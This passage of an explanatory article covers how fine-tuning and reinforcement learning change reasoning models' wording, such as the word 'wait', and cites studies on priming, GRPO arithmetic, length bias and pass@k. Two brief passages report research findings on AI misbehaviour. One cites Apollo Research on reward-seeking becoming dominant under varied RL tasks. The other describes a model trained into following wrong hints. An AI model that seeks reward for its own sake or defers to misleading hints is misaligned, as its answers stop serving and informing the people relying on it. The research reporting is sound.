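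After fine-tuning on 512 solutions, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, about twice as often as most of the distilled models. With 64 solutions, the rate was 1.60, the same as Phi-4-reasoning's. Deleting the word from the solutions lowered the rate to 0.03 at both sizes. The versions differed only in that word, so the model wrote "wait" because the examples contained it. Later RL removed the habit.

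This shows how easily SFT installs a phrase. To find out whether a small amount of fine-tuning can also install the behaviour, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four habits that they consider useful for solving problems:

- Verification is checking an intermediate result, as in "Let's verify this result by...".
- Backtracking is giving up an approach after noticing that it fails, as in "This approach won't work because...".
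- Subgoal setting is splitting a problem into manageable steps.
- Backward chaining is working from the desired result toward the starting point.

They first gave two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same RL training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

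Qwen's responses grew longer and more accurate from around step 30, as verification and backtracking became more frequent. Llama showed little of either throughout. Before RL, Qwen already showed more of all four behaviours than Llama, and Gandhi and colleagues suspected that this explained the different results. RL can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful attempts, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

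Gandhi and colleagues tested the idea by priming, a small amount of fine-tuning before RL. For this, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, such as backtracking alone or all four together. After this priming, Llama improved during RL at least as much as Qwen had. To check whether longer responses alone explained the gain, they also primed Llama with empty chains of thought and with chains of placeholder tokens of matching length. With these, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%.

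Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama only with solutions that showed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. After RL, it did as well as when it had been primed with correct solutions. They conclude that the presence of the behaviours matters more than the correctness of the answers.

That is plausible for this game, but a trace with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound checks. A Countdown trace can try five combinations, correctly work out that each misses the target, and then submit a bad expression. The experiment shows that a priming example doesn't need a correct final answer, but not that nonsense in the right style would be enough.

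Priming with Countdown solutions might also have taught Llama something specific to Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with general mathematical text. They searched 200,000 documents from two collections, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that verification and backtracking were rare in both. They then selected OpenWebMath documents that contained these behaviours and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with a line of thought and an answer. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this rewritten text, and trained a control model on a set of the same size and format that contained few of the behaviours. After RL on Countdown, the Llama model trained on the enriched text matched Qwen, while the control model improved little. Olmo 3's mid-training used about 12,000 times as many tokens, so a modest share of traces in such a mix could plausibly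 have a large effect on the results of later RL.

The evidence on behaviour is less direct than the word counts. Gandhi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label the behaviours, and its labels can distort a trend. The accuracy results don't depend on the labels, but they come from two small models and one game. They also measure how well a primed model learns from RL, not how well it solves problems straight after fine-tuning.

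The unprimed Qwen run shows that a model can stop writing out its checks and still search for an answer. Midway through RL, the model wrote checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on any of them.

### How much backtracking should the examples contain?

Cai and colleagues tested whether more backtracking in the fine-tuning examples makes later RL more effective, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three kinds of puzzle. They built the traces from the solutions of a search program rather than taking them from another language model. To each solution path they added a set number of detours in which the solver follows a wrong branch, detects the error and returns. They could therefore vary the amount of backtracking without changing the rest of the format. They fine-tuned the model on these traces and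 then applied RL.

| Puzzle | Best number of backtracks per example | Accuracy after RL with that number | Accuracy after RL with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D (find the rule that transforms a row of cells) | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

Adding one detour per example nearly doubled the final accuracy on Countdown. On Sudoku, five detours doubled it, but training broke down with one or ten. On Arc 1D, every added detour hurt performance. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems, with more possibilities to search, need more backtracking in the examples. Three puzzles are weak evidence for a general rule, and Arc 1D differs from the others in more than difficulty, because its solver tries out a small set of ready-made rules. The results do show that training on examples with more self-correction does not always help.

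They also complicate the claim that a model needs these behaviours before RL can help. In a separate experiment on eight tasks, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on short solutions written by an RL-trained copy of it. These solutions rarely contained words such as "wait". This preparation improved the results of RL on every task except Countdown and Sudoku, which reward systematic search. Gandhi and colleagues had tested only Countdown, so the two papers' findings may conflict less than they seem to. The comparison somewhat favours the short solutions, because they carry over what the model learned in the first round of RL.

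The two papers agree on the role of correct answers. Cai and colleagues had QwQ-32B write long Countdown traces and sorted them by whether the answer was right, wrong or missing. Models fine-tuned on each set reached similar results after RL. They then paired each puzzle with the solution to a different one, so the traces kept their structure, including the backtracking, but were unrelated to the question. Models fine-tuned on these traces scored 0% on all three puzzles, and RL did not restore their performance.

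### What fine-tuning copies: the form, and part of the skill

The results with shuffled traces are evidence against the idea that only style matters. Training on traces with wrong final answers did little harm, but training on traces that didn't address their questions ruined the model's performance. In the useful examples, each step depends on the problem and the steps before it, so a model that learns to continue such text has to learn some of the checking along with the words for it.

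Most of this improvement seems to come from the solutions used for fine-tuning, not from the word that opened their sentences. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Kou and colleagues compared the models that learned from "Wait," and from "Next," under a longer response limit. Straight after fine-tuning, the "Wait," model solved 43.9% of the problems and the "Next," model solved 40.2%. The base model had solved under 20% before fine-tuning, although with a shorter limit.

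The same model also clearly learned to start a recheck more reliably than to finish one. After training on the 512 "Wait," solutions, it hit the 3,072-token limit in nearly half of its responses, even though those solutions were short and complete. About 15% of the responses looped. Kou and colleagues did not show that "wait" caused the looping.

Models may already have some of this skill before they are fine-tuned on traces. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* includes an example from a partly pretrained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Asked which input makes a short Python function return a given string, the model repeated the string. When the researchers gave it back its wrong answer followed by "Wait,", it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and found the right input. This is a single example, but it suggests that fine-tuning on traces can work partly by teaching a model to start a recheck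 that it could already carry out.

With enough traces, SFT alone can produce strong reasoning performance. In his lecture on reasoning models, Lambert gives the example of OpenThinker3-7B, which was trained only with SFT, on 1.2 million examples with traces by QwQ-32B. In his later slides, he writes that developers can build great models mostly with SFT, but that SFT only raises the probability of the examples, while RL makes a model's own failed attempts less probable. A trace shows where the teacher doubted a step, but the student will often make mistakes at other steps.

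## How can a reward on the final answer change the words before it?

Reinforcement learning changes wording by comparing whole responses. If a phrase is more common in responses that reach the right answer than in those that don't, training makes it more frequent, whether or not it helped. Training can't reinforce a phrase that appears in none of the responses, which is the main reason RL makes phrases the model already uses more common and seldom introduces new ones.

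### A group of eight responses

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) handles each problem in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G responses.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives response i a reward Rᵢ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / σ, where m is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in the others.

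Suppose a model answers the pencil problem eight times, and four of the responses end with 69. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The table shows the total push on "wait", assuming the word occurs at most once per response and all the responses are equally long.

| Responses that contain "wait" | How many of them are correct | Total push on "wait" |
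|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

When the total is 0, as in the second row, the model can still learn where "wait" belongs, though the word's overall rate may stay the same. One push makes "wait" more likely after the text that preceded it in the correct response, and the other makes it less likely after the different text that preceded it in the wrong one.

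If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0, so the group has no effect. Developers sometimes replace such groups. The recipe in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) samples 16 responses per prompt and samples again when all the rewards are equal.

In full, the quantity that GRPO maximises is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρ Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ]

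where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip function limits how far one batch can move a token. With ε = 0.2, a word that starts at 1% gains nothing more from that batch once it has passed 1.2%.

### Why a missing phrase usually stays missing

The arithmetic resembles that of SFT, except that the advantage multiplies each step. If the model wrote token y, training changes the score of a token w in proportion to

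A × (1 − p(w)) if w is y, and −A × p(w) if it is not

where p(w) is the probability of w at that point. SFT corresponds to an advantage of +1 for every token of every example. Someone can write "Wait" into an SFT example, but in RL the model has to produce it first.

All eight responses start from the same prompt, so "Wait" has the same probability of being the first word in each. If none of them begins with "Wait", only the second case applies, and each response's change is −A × p("Wait"). These changes add up to 0 because the advantages do. Later in the responses, the contexts differ and the sum is no longer exactly 0, but each change is still proportional to the word's probability, so it is tiny for a word with a probability of one in 100,000.

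This calculation treats each score as a separate number. A real network computes all its scores from the same parameters, so an update that favours one word can also change the score of a word that no response contained. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured both effects in small models they trained from scratch on puzzle games (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026). In one puzzle, a key opens a chest four times out of five. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work, and the researchers controlled how often the training games showed a switch to the hammer at that point.

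When the games showed the hammer in one of 23 such decisions, nine of ten RL runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. RL even cut the small probability the model had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would use the rare action and win. A run had an even chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups expected, and a 90% chance with about 80. If each attempt has probability q of using the action and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 0.001 and N = 16, that is 1.6%, so it would take about 2,200 groups to get 35 with a success. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none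 of the earlier 90 had learned.

Because the model used the same parameters for every rule, learning on some rules also changed its behavior on others. Most runs learned to switch tools after a failure on all nine tested puzzle rules or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other rules had given it a general habit of switching tools after a failure.

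The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles, and the models had at most 85 million parameters. But the dependence on budget matters for the largest runs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run with over 100 million responses. In a run of that size, a habit that initially appears in one response per million would appear about 100 times, even if training did not encourage it.

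Rarity may therefore not fully explain why "wait" stayed absent from the zero-RL runs that Kou and colleagues examined. The base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B never wrote "wait" in 424,454 tokens, but the true rate could still be as high as about seven per million. At that rate, a run that samples a billion tokens would contain the word thousands of times. To spread, "wait" would also have to accompany correct answers more often than the wording it replaces. Qwen2.5 models already write "however", and a response that rechecks a step after "however" earns the same reward as one that does so after "wait".

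### Phrases that spread by association

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how a trait changes when the reward doesn't target it. Let s be the number of times "wait" occurs in a response, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average number of occurrences then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

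The Price equation in biology is a fuller version of this, and describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose an update makes each correct response in the pencil group 10% more probable and each wrong one 10% less. If both responses with "wait" are correct, the average rises from 0.25 to (1.1 + 1.1)/8 = 0.275 per response. If only one is correct, the average stays at (1.1 + 0.9)/8 = 0.25. If no possible response contains the word, s is always 0, so the covariance is also 0.

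The formula doesn't require the phrase to cause the success. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on the correct answer. In a later test, the model followed almost every wrong hint if the training hints had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right 25% of the time, which is chance level with four options. The habit spread because it accompanied reward during training, and the formula's estimate of the change was within 0.033 of the measured one. However, the formula explains changes only after the fact and can't forecast a run, because the correlations change as the model learns.

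How common a phrase is before RL begins also matters. Suppose "wait" appears in 20% of responses and "hold on" in 2%, and responses containing either phrase are equally likely to be correct. "Wait" is then reinforced ten times as often. The research group Geodesic includes such "rich-get-richer dynamics" in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *Echo Chamber* that RL amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. According to Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' summary of that work, models pretrained on known data converged during RL on one of the output formats in that data. A model with several ways of announcing a recheck might settle on one of them for the same reason.

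The variety of training tasks can also influence which strategies a model learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The paper focuses mainly on misaligned traits, such as seeking reward for its own sake. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis that enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

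The prediction might extend to wording. "Let me check that" fits a geometry proof, a failing program and a chemistry question, so training on any of them can reinforce it, while only some mathematics problems can reinforce "Let me complete the square". Training on a broader range of RL tasks would then favour general phrases of self-correction over specialised phrases, provided that the general ones accompany success in most of the tasks.

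### Length, limits and other pressures on wording

GRPO's formula divides each response's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues showed that this biases training toward longer responses among wrong ones and shorter responses among correct ones. For example, with an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a wrong response of 100 tokens but only 0.001 for one of 1,000 tokens.

Dividing by length also means that the pushes in the worked example no longer cancel. If "wait" occurs once in a short correct response and once in a long wrong one, the pushes are +0.01 and −0.001, so the word becomes more likely overall. It becomes less likely if the lengths are reversed. Training therefore only slightly discourages each word of self-doubt in a long wrong response.

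Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias, toward problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The division triples every advantage when one response in eight is correct (σ is about 0.33), but only doubles them when four are correct. So wording that happens to accompany a rare success on a hard problem gets extra weight.

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which drops both divisions. In their experiments, it stopped wrong responses from growing longer and kept the gains in reasoning. They suggest that the length bias may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many readers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also found the same bias in several popular implementations of PPO, an earlier RL algorithm.

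Responses can also grow because longer ones are more often right. *How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) isolates this cause with a task that has only two kinds of response. A model sees a row of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. In 25% of its training examples, the solution multiplies the numbers one at a time, and in the rest it gives the answer immediately. The model learned the long method well, so its long responses were nearly always right, but its short ones were guesses that were right half the time.

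Suppose each round of RL trains the model to imitate its own correct responses. If 25% of all responses are long and always correct, and the rest are short and correct half the time, then long responses make up 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 40% of the correct ones. The odds of a long response double each round, so the next rounds raise their share to 57%, 73% and 84%. In the actual experiments, a few rounds of RL raised the model's accuracy from guessing to 100% and lengthened its most probable response from 1 token to 50, although the reward did not depend on length. Any phrases typical of long solutions would also have become more common.

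A limit on response length has the opposite effect. A response that reaches the limit before giving its final answer normally gets no reward, even if the right number already appears in the text. Training then makes another "Wait, let me check" less likely if it used up the tokens needed for the answer. The limit affects only responses near it, whereas a length penalty can reduce the reward for every extra token.

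Some developers also add a KL penalty, which keeps the model's word probabilities near those of a reference model, usually the one that RL started from. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ p(w) log[p(w) / p_ref(w)]

with the sum running over the possible next words and β setting the strength. Raising "wait" from 1% to 10% at some point in a text adds about 0.14 to the KL term there. Raising it from 0.001% to 10% adds about 0.83, nearly six times as much. The penalty therefore resists new words more strongly than growth in familiar ones. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a strong KL penalty meant that a run needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to learn the rare action.

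Liu and colleagues explain why many reasoning recipes omit the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Developers originally used it with learned reward models, which score text unreliably when it differs from their training data. A program that checks the final answer is just as reliable however strange the preceding text becomes. Without the penalty, the reward and other pressures can push the model's wording further from the reference.

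The last of these pressures is the sampling temperature, a number τ that divides all the scores before the model converts them into probabilities. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 1% and one alternative has the other 99%. At τ = 1.5 the probability of "wait" becomes 4.5%, and at τ = 0.75 it becomes 0.2%. A higher temperature gives rare phrases more chances to appear in a correct response but also produces more mistakes. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same growth in response length at temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 1.5 with most algorithms, but a method that trains only on responses with a correct final answer became unstable at the high temperature.

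### Vestigial reasoning

A phrase can remain in a model's reasoning after it stops being useful. Suppose that early in training a model often gets 7 × 12 wrong, and responses containing "Wait, is that correct?" tend to catch the mistake, so training makes the phrase more common. Later the model multiplies correctly at the first attempt, and all eight responses in a group earn 1, with or without the phrase. Every advantage is then 0, so training doesn't make the phrase less common again. Some alignment researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function through evolution.

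A phrase can become vestigial even if it never helped the model catch a mistake. It only needs to have appeared more often in correct responses while the model was still learning the task, as the habit of following hints did.

Soubki and colleagues observed a similar pattern inside a model. They tracked 15 features, which are recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, during 20 steps of RL on grade-school mathematics. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. Both kinds levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving. The researchers didn't test whether the features still served a purpose, so the result supports only the first part of the explanation, that a trait rises early and then stays level.

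*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* warns that a convention from SFT can disappear quickly during RL if no reward depends on it. Kou and colleagues saw RL remove the word "wait" that fine-tuning had taught a small model, and in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, the Qwen model stopped commenting on its failed attempts. When a phrase doesn't affect reward, how often it appears depends on the rest of training. Updates for other problems, the length limit and the KL penalty can each preserve it or make it rarer.

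### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

For problem solving, researchers usually test for sharpening with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time has an average pass@1 of 17.5% and an average pass@32 of about 90%. If RL raises the first problem to 95% and lowers the second to 0, average pass@1 rises to 47.5% because the model solves the first problem more reliably. Average pass@32 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

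These figures measure which problems a model can solve. That may change independently of the model's wording, as it did in Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. A model could also pick up a new phrase without solving any new problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this kind of trade-off in a range of open models. RL improved the first attempt, but as the number of attempts (k) grew, the base model caught up and eventually did better. Yue and colleagues proposed that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning and that RL only makes them easier to sample. *ProRL* (2025) found new reasoning patterns after prolonged RL, though it also reported some losses in pass@k. Its researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the models could really explore.

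Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates the base model's reasoning ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They therefore counted a response as correct only if its answer was right and another language model approved its reasoning. By this measure, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on easier problems, and RL brought no improvement on a benchmark with many physics questions.

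The result depends on the judge, and a judge can be biased toward one of the two models, as Kou and colleagues found when they tested automatic labels for revision. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by checking some cases by hand and repeating each judgment several times. Their programming results don't depend on a judge of reasoning, because a model is very unlikely to guess a working program. In those tests, RL raised pass@k on most versions of the benchmark they used.

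They also argue that a reward on the answer can improve the reasoning before it, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Responses with sound reasoning then have a higher average advantage, so GRPO makes them more probable. Unsound reasoning still earns a reward when it happens to reach the right answer.

The conflicting results may instead depend on what training came before RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied RL to checkpoints along the way, either directly or after SFT on solutions to the same problems. After SFT, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics and slightly lowered pass@32, which is sharpening. RL applied directly to a base checkpoint raised both. At a very early checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct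 RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned the solutions during SFT, so there was little left to discover through RL.

The results from early checkpoints are less reliable than those figures suggest. According to a companion post, also called *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), some early runs failed to improve, and the researchers reported the best of four. They also stopped at k = 32, whereas a base model may need hundreds of attempts to catch up.

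The rule that sharpening follows SFT doesn't fit all the larger models either. Wen and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-32B model that went straight from base model to RL, yet by ordinary pass@k it showed the same pattern that Yue and colleagues had described. Conversely, the programming model that improved at large k started from a distilled model, so it had already had SFT. Qwen2.5 may be a special case, because its base models answer questions so readily that Liu and colleagues suspected the mathematical versions were pretrained on question-and-answer text. Such a model could behave as if it had been through SFT. The programming result is harder to reconcile with the rule, unless sharpening depends on whether the SFT examples covered the same problems as the RL.

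RL seems to disturb the rest of a model less than SFT does. On six general benchmarks outside mathematics, Bansal and colleagues found that SFT lowered their model's scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while direct RL barely changed them. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that RL forgets less because learning from a model's own samples favours solutions close to the original model. The same tendency would help explain why RL so often builds on phrases a model already has.

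## Does more reinforcement learning make reasoning longer and more expressive?

More reinforcement learning (RL) often makes reasoning longer and more expressive, but the amount of RL doesn't reliably predict either. In one public run that started from a base model that already wrote "wait", the word's frequency more than tripled, then partly declined. In another experiment, RL removed the word entirely while accuracy nearly doubled. Response length varies just as much, because it depends on the reward, the tasks and the length limit as well as the amount of training.

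### Comparing checkpoints and comparing models

The best evidence comes from checkpoints saved during a single training run. They share a base model and a recipe, so differences between them mostly reflect the RL that took place in between. Released models usually differ in many more ways. For example, R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 descend from the same base model, and R1 writes far more self-questioning text. But R1 also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on curated traces, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT.

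Comparing checkpoints has weaknesses too. Developers sometimes change the training conditions partway through a run, as DeepSeek did when it doubled R1-Zero's response length limit. Most series of checkpoints also come from a single run, so the confidence interval around a checkpoint's marker rate covers random variation in the responses sampled from that checkpoint, but not variation between training runs.

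### "Wait" during the Olmo 3 run

Kou and colleagues studied nine checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 RL-Zero model, which the Allen Institute trained on mathematics directly from the base model. They sampled two solutions to each MATH-500 problem from each checkpoint. The base model wrote "wait" 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was about 1.6 times as high at step 400 and reached 17.0 at step 1,900, then dropped to 12.4 by the released final checkpoint, an unknown number of steps later. Accuracy rose from about 52% to 85% over the run.

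The way the model wrote the word also changed.

| Measure | Base model | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "wait" per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Occurrences that open a sentence | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| Occurrences written as "Wait," with the comma | 88.9% | 37.5% |
| Occurrences that continue a chain such as "Wait, wait" | 11.8% | 21.3% |
| Length of sentences that open with the word | 11.8 words | 6.1 words |

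Most of the commas disappeared abruptly, between steps 1,000 and 1,900. Historical linguists call this kind of loss attrition and associate it with words that are turning into grammatical markers.

For one problem that the model solved at three checkpoints, the base model's trace is 2,162 tokens long and contains "wait" 10 times. The trace from step 700 is slightly shorter and contains the word 16 times, and the final trace contains it 36 times in 2,764 tokens. In the base model's trace, "wait" introduces questions about a result, such as "Wait, that can't be right." The final trace also includes "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already correct. The final trace is much more expressive by a simple count of markers, but each marker came with half as many words, so doubts are not explained any more fully.

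Among responses that finished within the limit, the marker rate also rose more on easy problems than on hard ones. It went from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on the 2024 AIME. If marker use tracked difficulty, we would expect a larger rise on the AIME, although counting only finished responses leaves out some of the longest AIME attempts.

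### Runs that start from other models

Other RL runs changed the rate much less. Kou and colleagues measured several models before and after RL, including Xiaomi's MiMo, whose base model also writes "wait" often.

| RL run | Training before RL | "wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | base model only | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8% → 76.4% |
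| MiMo-7B-RL | SFT | 3.77 → 6.65 | 85.6% → 87.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | SFT and preference tuning | 3.86 → 4.52 | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | SFT and preference tuning | 4.52 → 4.23 | 91.4% → 93.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | SFT on traces | 1.56 → 2.58 | 93.0% → 91.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | distillation from R1 | 5.04 → 4.15 | 80.1% → 89.1% |

Kou and colleagues conclude in their abstract that RL after SFT barely changes the marker. This fits both sizes of Olmo 3 Think, but the marker's rate rose by three-quarters in MiMo-7B-RL, which also had SFT first. The two MiMo runs started at different rates and ended at almost the same one. The final rate might depend more on the developer's recipe than on the training stage before RL, though two runs can't establish that.

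The Olmo 3 Think models may have changed little because they had little left to learn on these problems. They already solved nine in ten before RL, and a group of responses that are all correct has no effect on training. Even so, at 7 billion parameters, the share of the word's uses written with a comma rose from 55.0% to 78.2%, whereas in RL-Zero it fell.

Whether the use of "wait" rises or falls with RL can depend on which responses are counted. DeepScaleR's rate falls across all responses but rises from 3.65 to 4.07 among finished ones. Before RL, the responses that hit the length limit must have had a higher rate than the rest, since including them raises the average.

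### An experiment in which RL removed the word

Kou and colleagues also tested how RL affects a marker that a model learned shortly beforehand. After fine-tuning on 512 solutions containing "Wait," the small Qwen2.5-Math model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They then applied RL to this model. They had predicted that it would use the word even more often.

After 400 steps of GRPO, the model never wrote "wait" in 3,066,514 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and its average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

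The shrinkage suggests a simple explanation. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the 3,072-token limit, so they earned no reward. RL therefore favoured short responses, and "wait" might have vanished only because it was common in the long ones. Kou and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- Among finished responses alone, the rate fell just as completely, from 6.91 to 0.
- A version fine-tuned on only 64 solutions hit the limit in 18.5% of its responses. Its rate started at 1.60, and after RL the word appeared twice in about 2.5 million tokens.
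- They repeated the main experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The rate among finished responses fell from 7.45 to under 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

About 0.03% of the original rate remained under the longer limit, below the one-fifth threshold they had set in advance for concluding that RL penalised the marker itself.

Length may still explain some of the loss of "wait", because 23.3% of the fine-tuned responses reached even the longer limit. RL may also not have worked against "wait" in particular, since it removed 88% of the "Next," openings when the fine-tuning solutions began their sentences with that neutral word. Much of the loss may therefore be a move away from the style of the fine-tuning examples, though "wait" disappeared more thoroughly than "Next,".

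With the longer limit, the model that had learned "Next," improved from 40.2% to 66.6%, almost the same result as its counterpart. It never wrote "wait" during the final test, so the word was not necessary for the improvement.

RL may have amplified "wait" in Olmo 3 and erased it here because the two models learned the word from different sources. Olmo 3's base model had seen it in a huge number of traces, where it often introduced a real recheck. The small Qwen model had learned it from a few hundred short solutions, where it was little more than an opening word. RL reinforces phrases that accompany correct answers, and there is less reason to expect a word that introduces nothing in particular to accompany them. Kou and colleagues leave open how much is due to the source and how much to the training recipe.

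### When traces grow longer

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, which suggested that RL naturally lengthens reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that this growth can get out of control. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from an early version of QwQ-32B, then applied RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models' traces grew until they filled the 16,000-token context window, the most text the model could handle in that set-up. Responses that exceeded the limit could not earn the reward, and accuracy collapsed.

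The share of responses that exceeded the length limit eventually levelled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as the limit acting as a hidden length penalty, even when the reward doesn't include one. With the same number of training samples, a limit of 8,000 tokens gave better results than either 4,000 or 16,000. They suspect that models need more training to learn to use a higher limit.

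To stabilise the growth, they made the reward depend on length as well as correctness. Correct responses always scored higher than wrong ones. Among correct responses, shorter ones scored higher, and among wrong responses, longer ones were penalised less. This encourages a model to stop early when it is likely to be right and to keep working when it is not. This "cosine reward", named after the curve they used, made both length and training accuracy much steadier.

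Small changes to the reward could change the length of reasoning traces. When longer correct responses received a higher reward, traces grew very rapidly. Traces also grew when Yeo and colleagues lowered the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones, because ending with an answer was worthwhile only if it was very likely to be right.

With enough training, the model also began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, which brought the milder penalty for long wrong responses. As its traces grew longer, they became less expressive, with fewer uses of "alternatively", the word that Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of branching to a new approach. Penalizing repeated word sequences shortened the traces and improved accuracy.

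Yeo and colleagues also produced the reverse problem, in which a model changes direction more often but reasons less well. Some RL algorithms use a discount factor, which gives a token less credit the further it is from the reward. With a factor of 0.99, a token 500 places before the end gets under 1% of the credit. When they lowered the factor for the correctness reward, the model switched approaches more often, abandoned any that didn't quickly lead to an answer, and became less accurate. They suggest that the early steps of a good solution had received too little credit.

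### RL that improves accuracy without longer or more reflective text

Yeo and colleagues also applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%. They measured reflection by counting "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however" throughout the run, and found no substantial increase.

Response length dropped early in the run and then recovered, but it never exceeded the base model's. A chart that began at the low point would show steady growth. Yeo and colleagues doubt that this growth came from new reasoning, because the model's word probabilities were moving back toward the base model's at the same time. They suspect that the KL penalty pulled the responses back to their old length.

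They give two possible reasons why this run didn't resemble R1-Zero's. A 7-billion-parameter model may be too small to develop the behaviour quickly, or Qwen2.5-Math may have seen too many short solutions in pretraining. They think size is more likely to be the main limit. But Kou and colleagues later examined runs on other base models, including some with up to 32 billion parameters, and "wait" remained nearly absent, so size alone doesn't seem to be enough.

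### The tasks affect length

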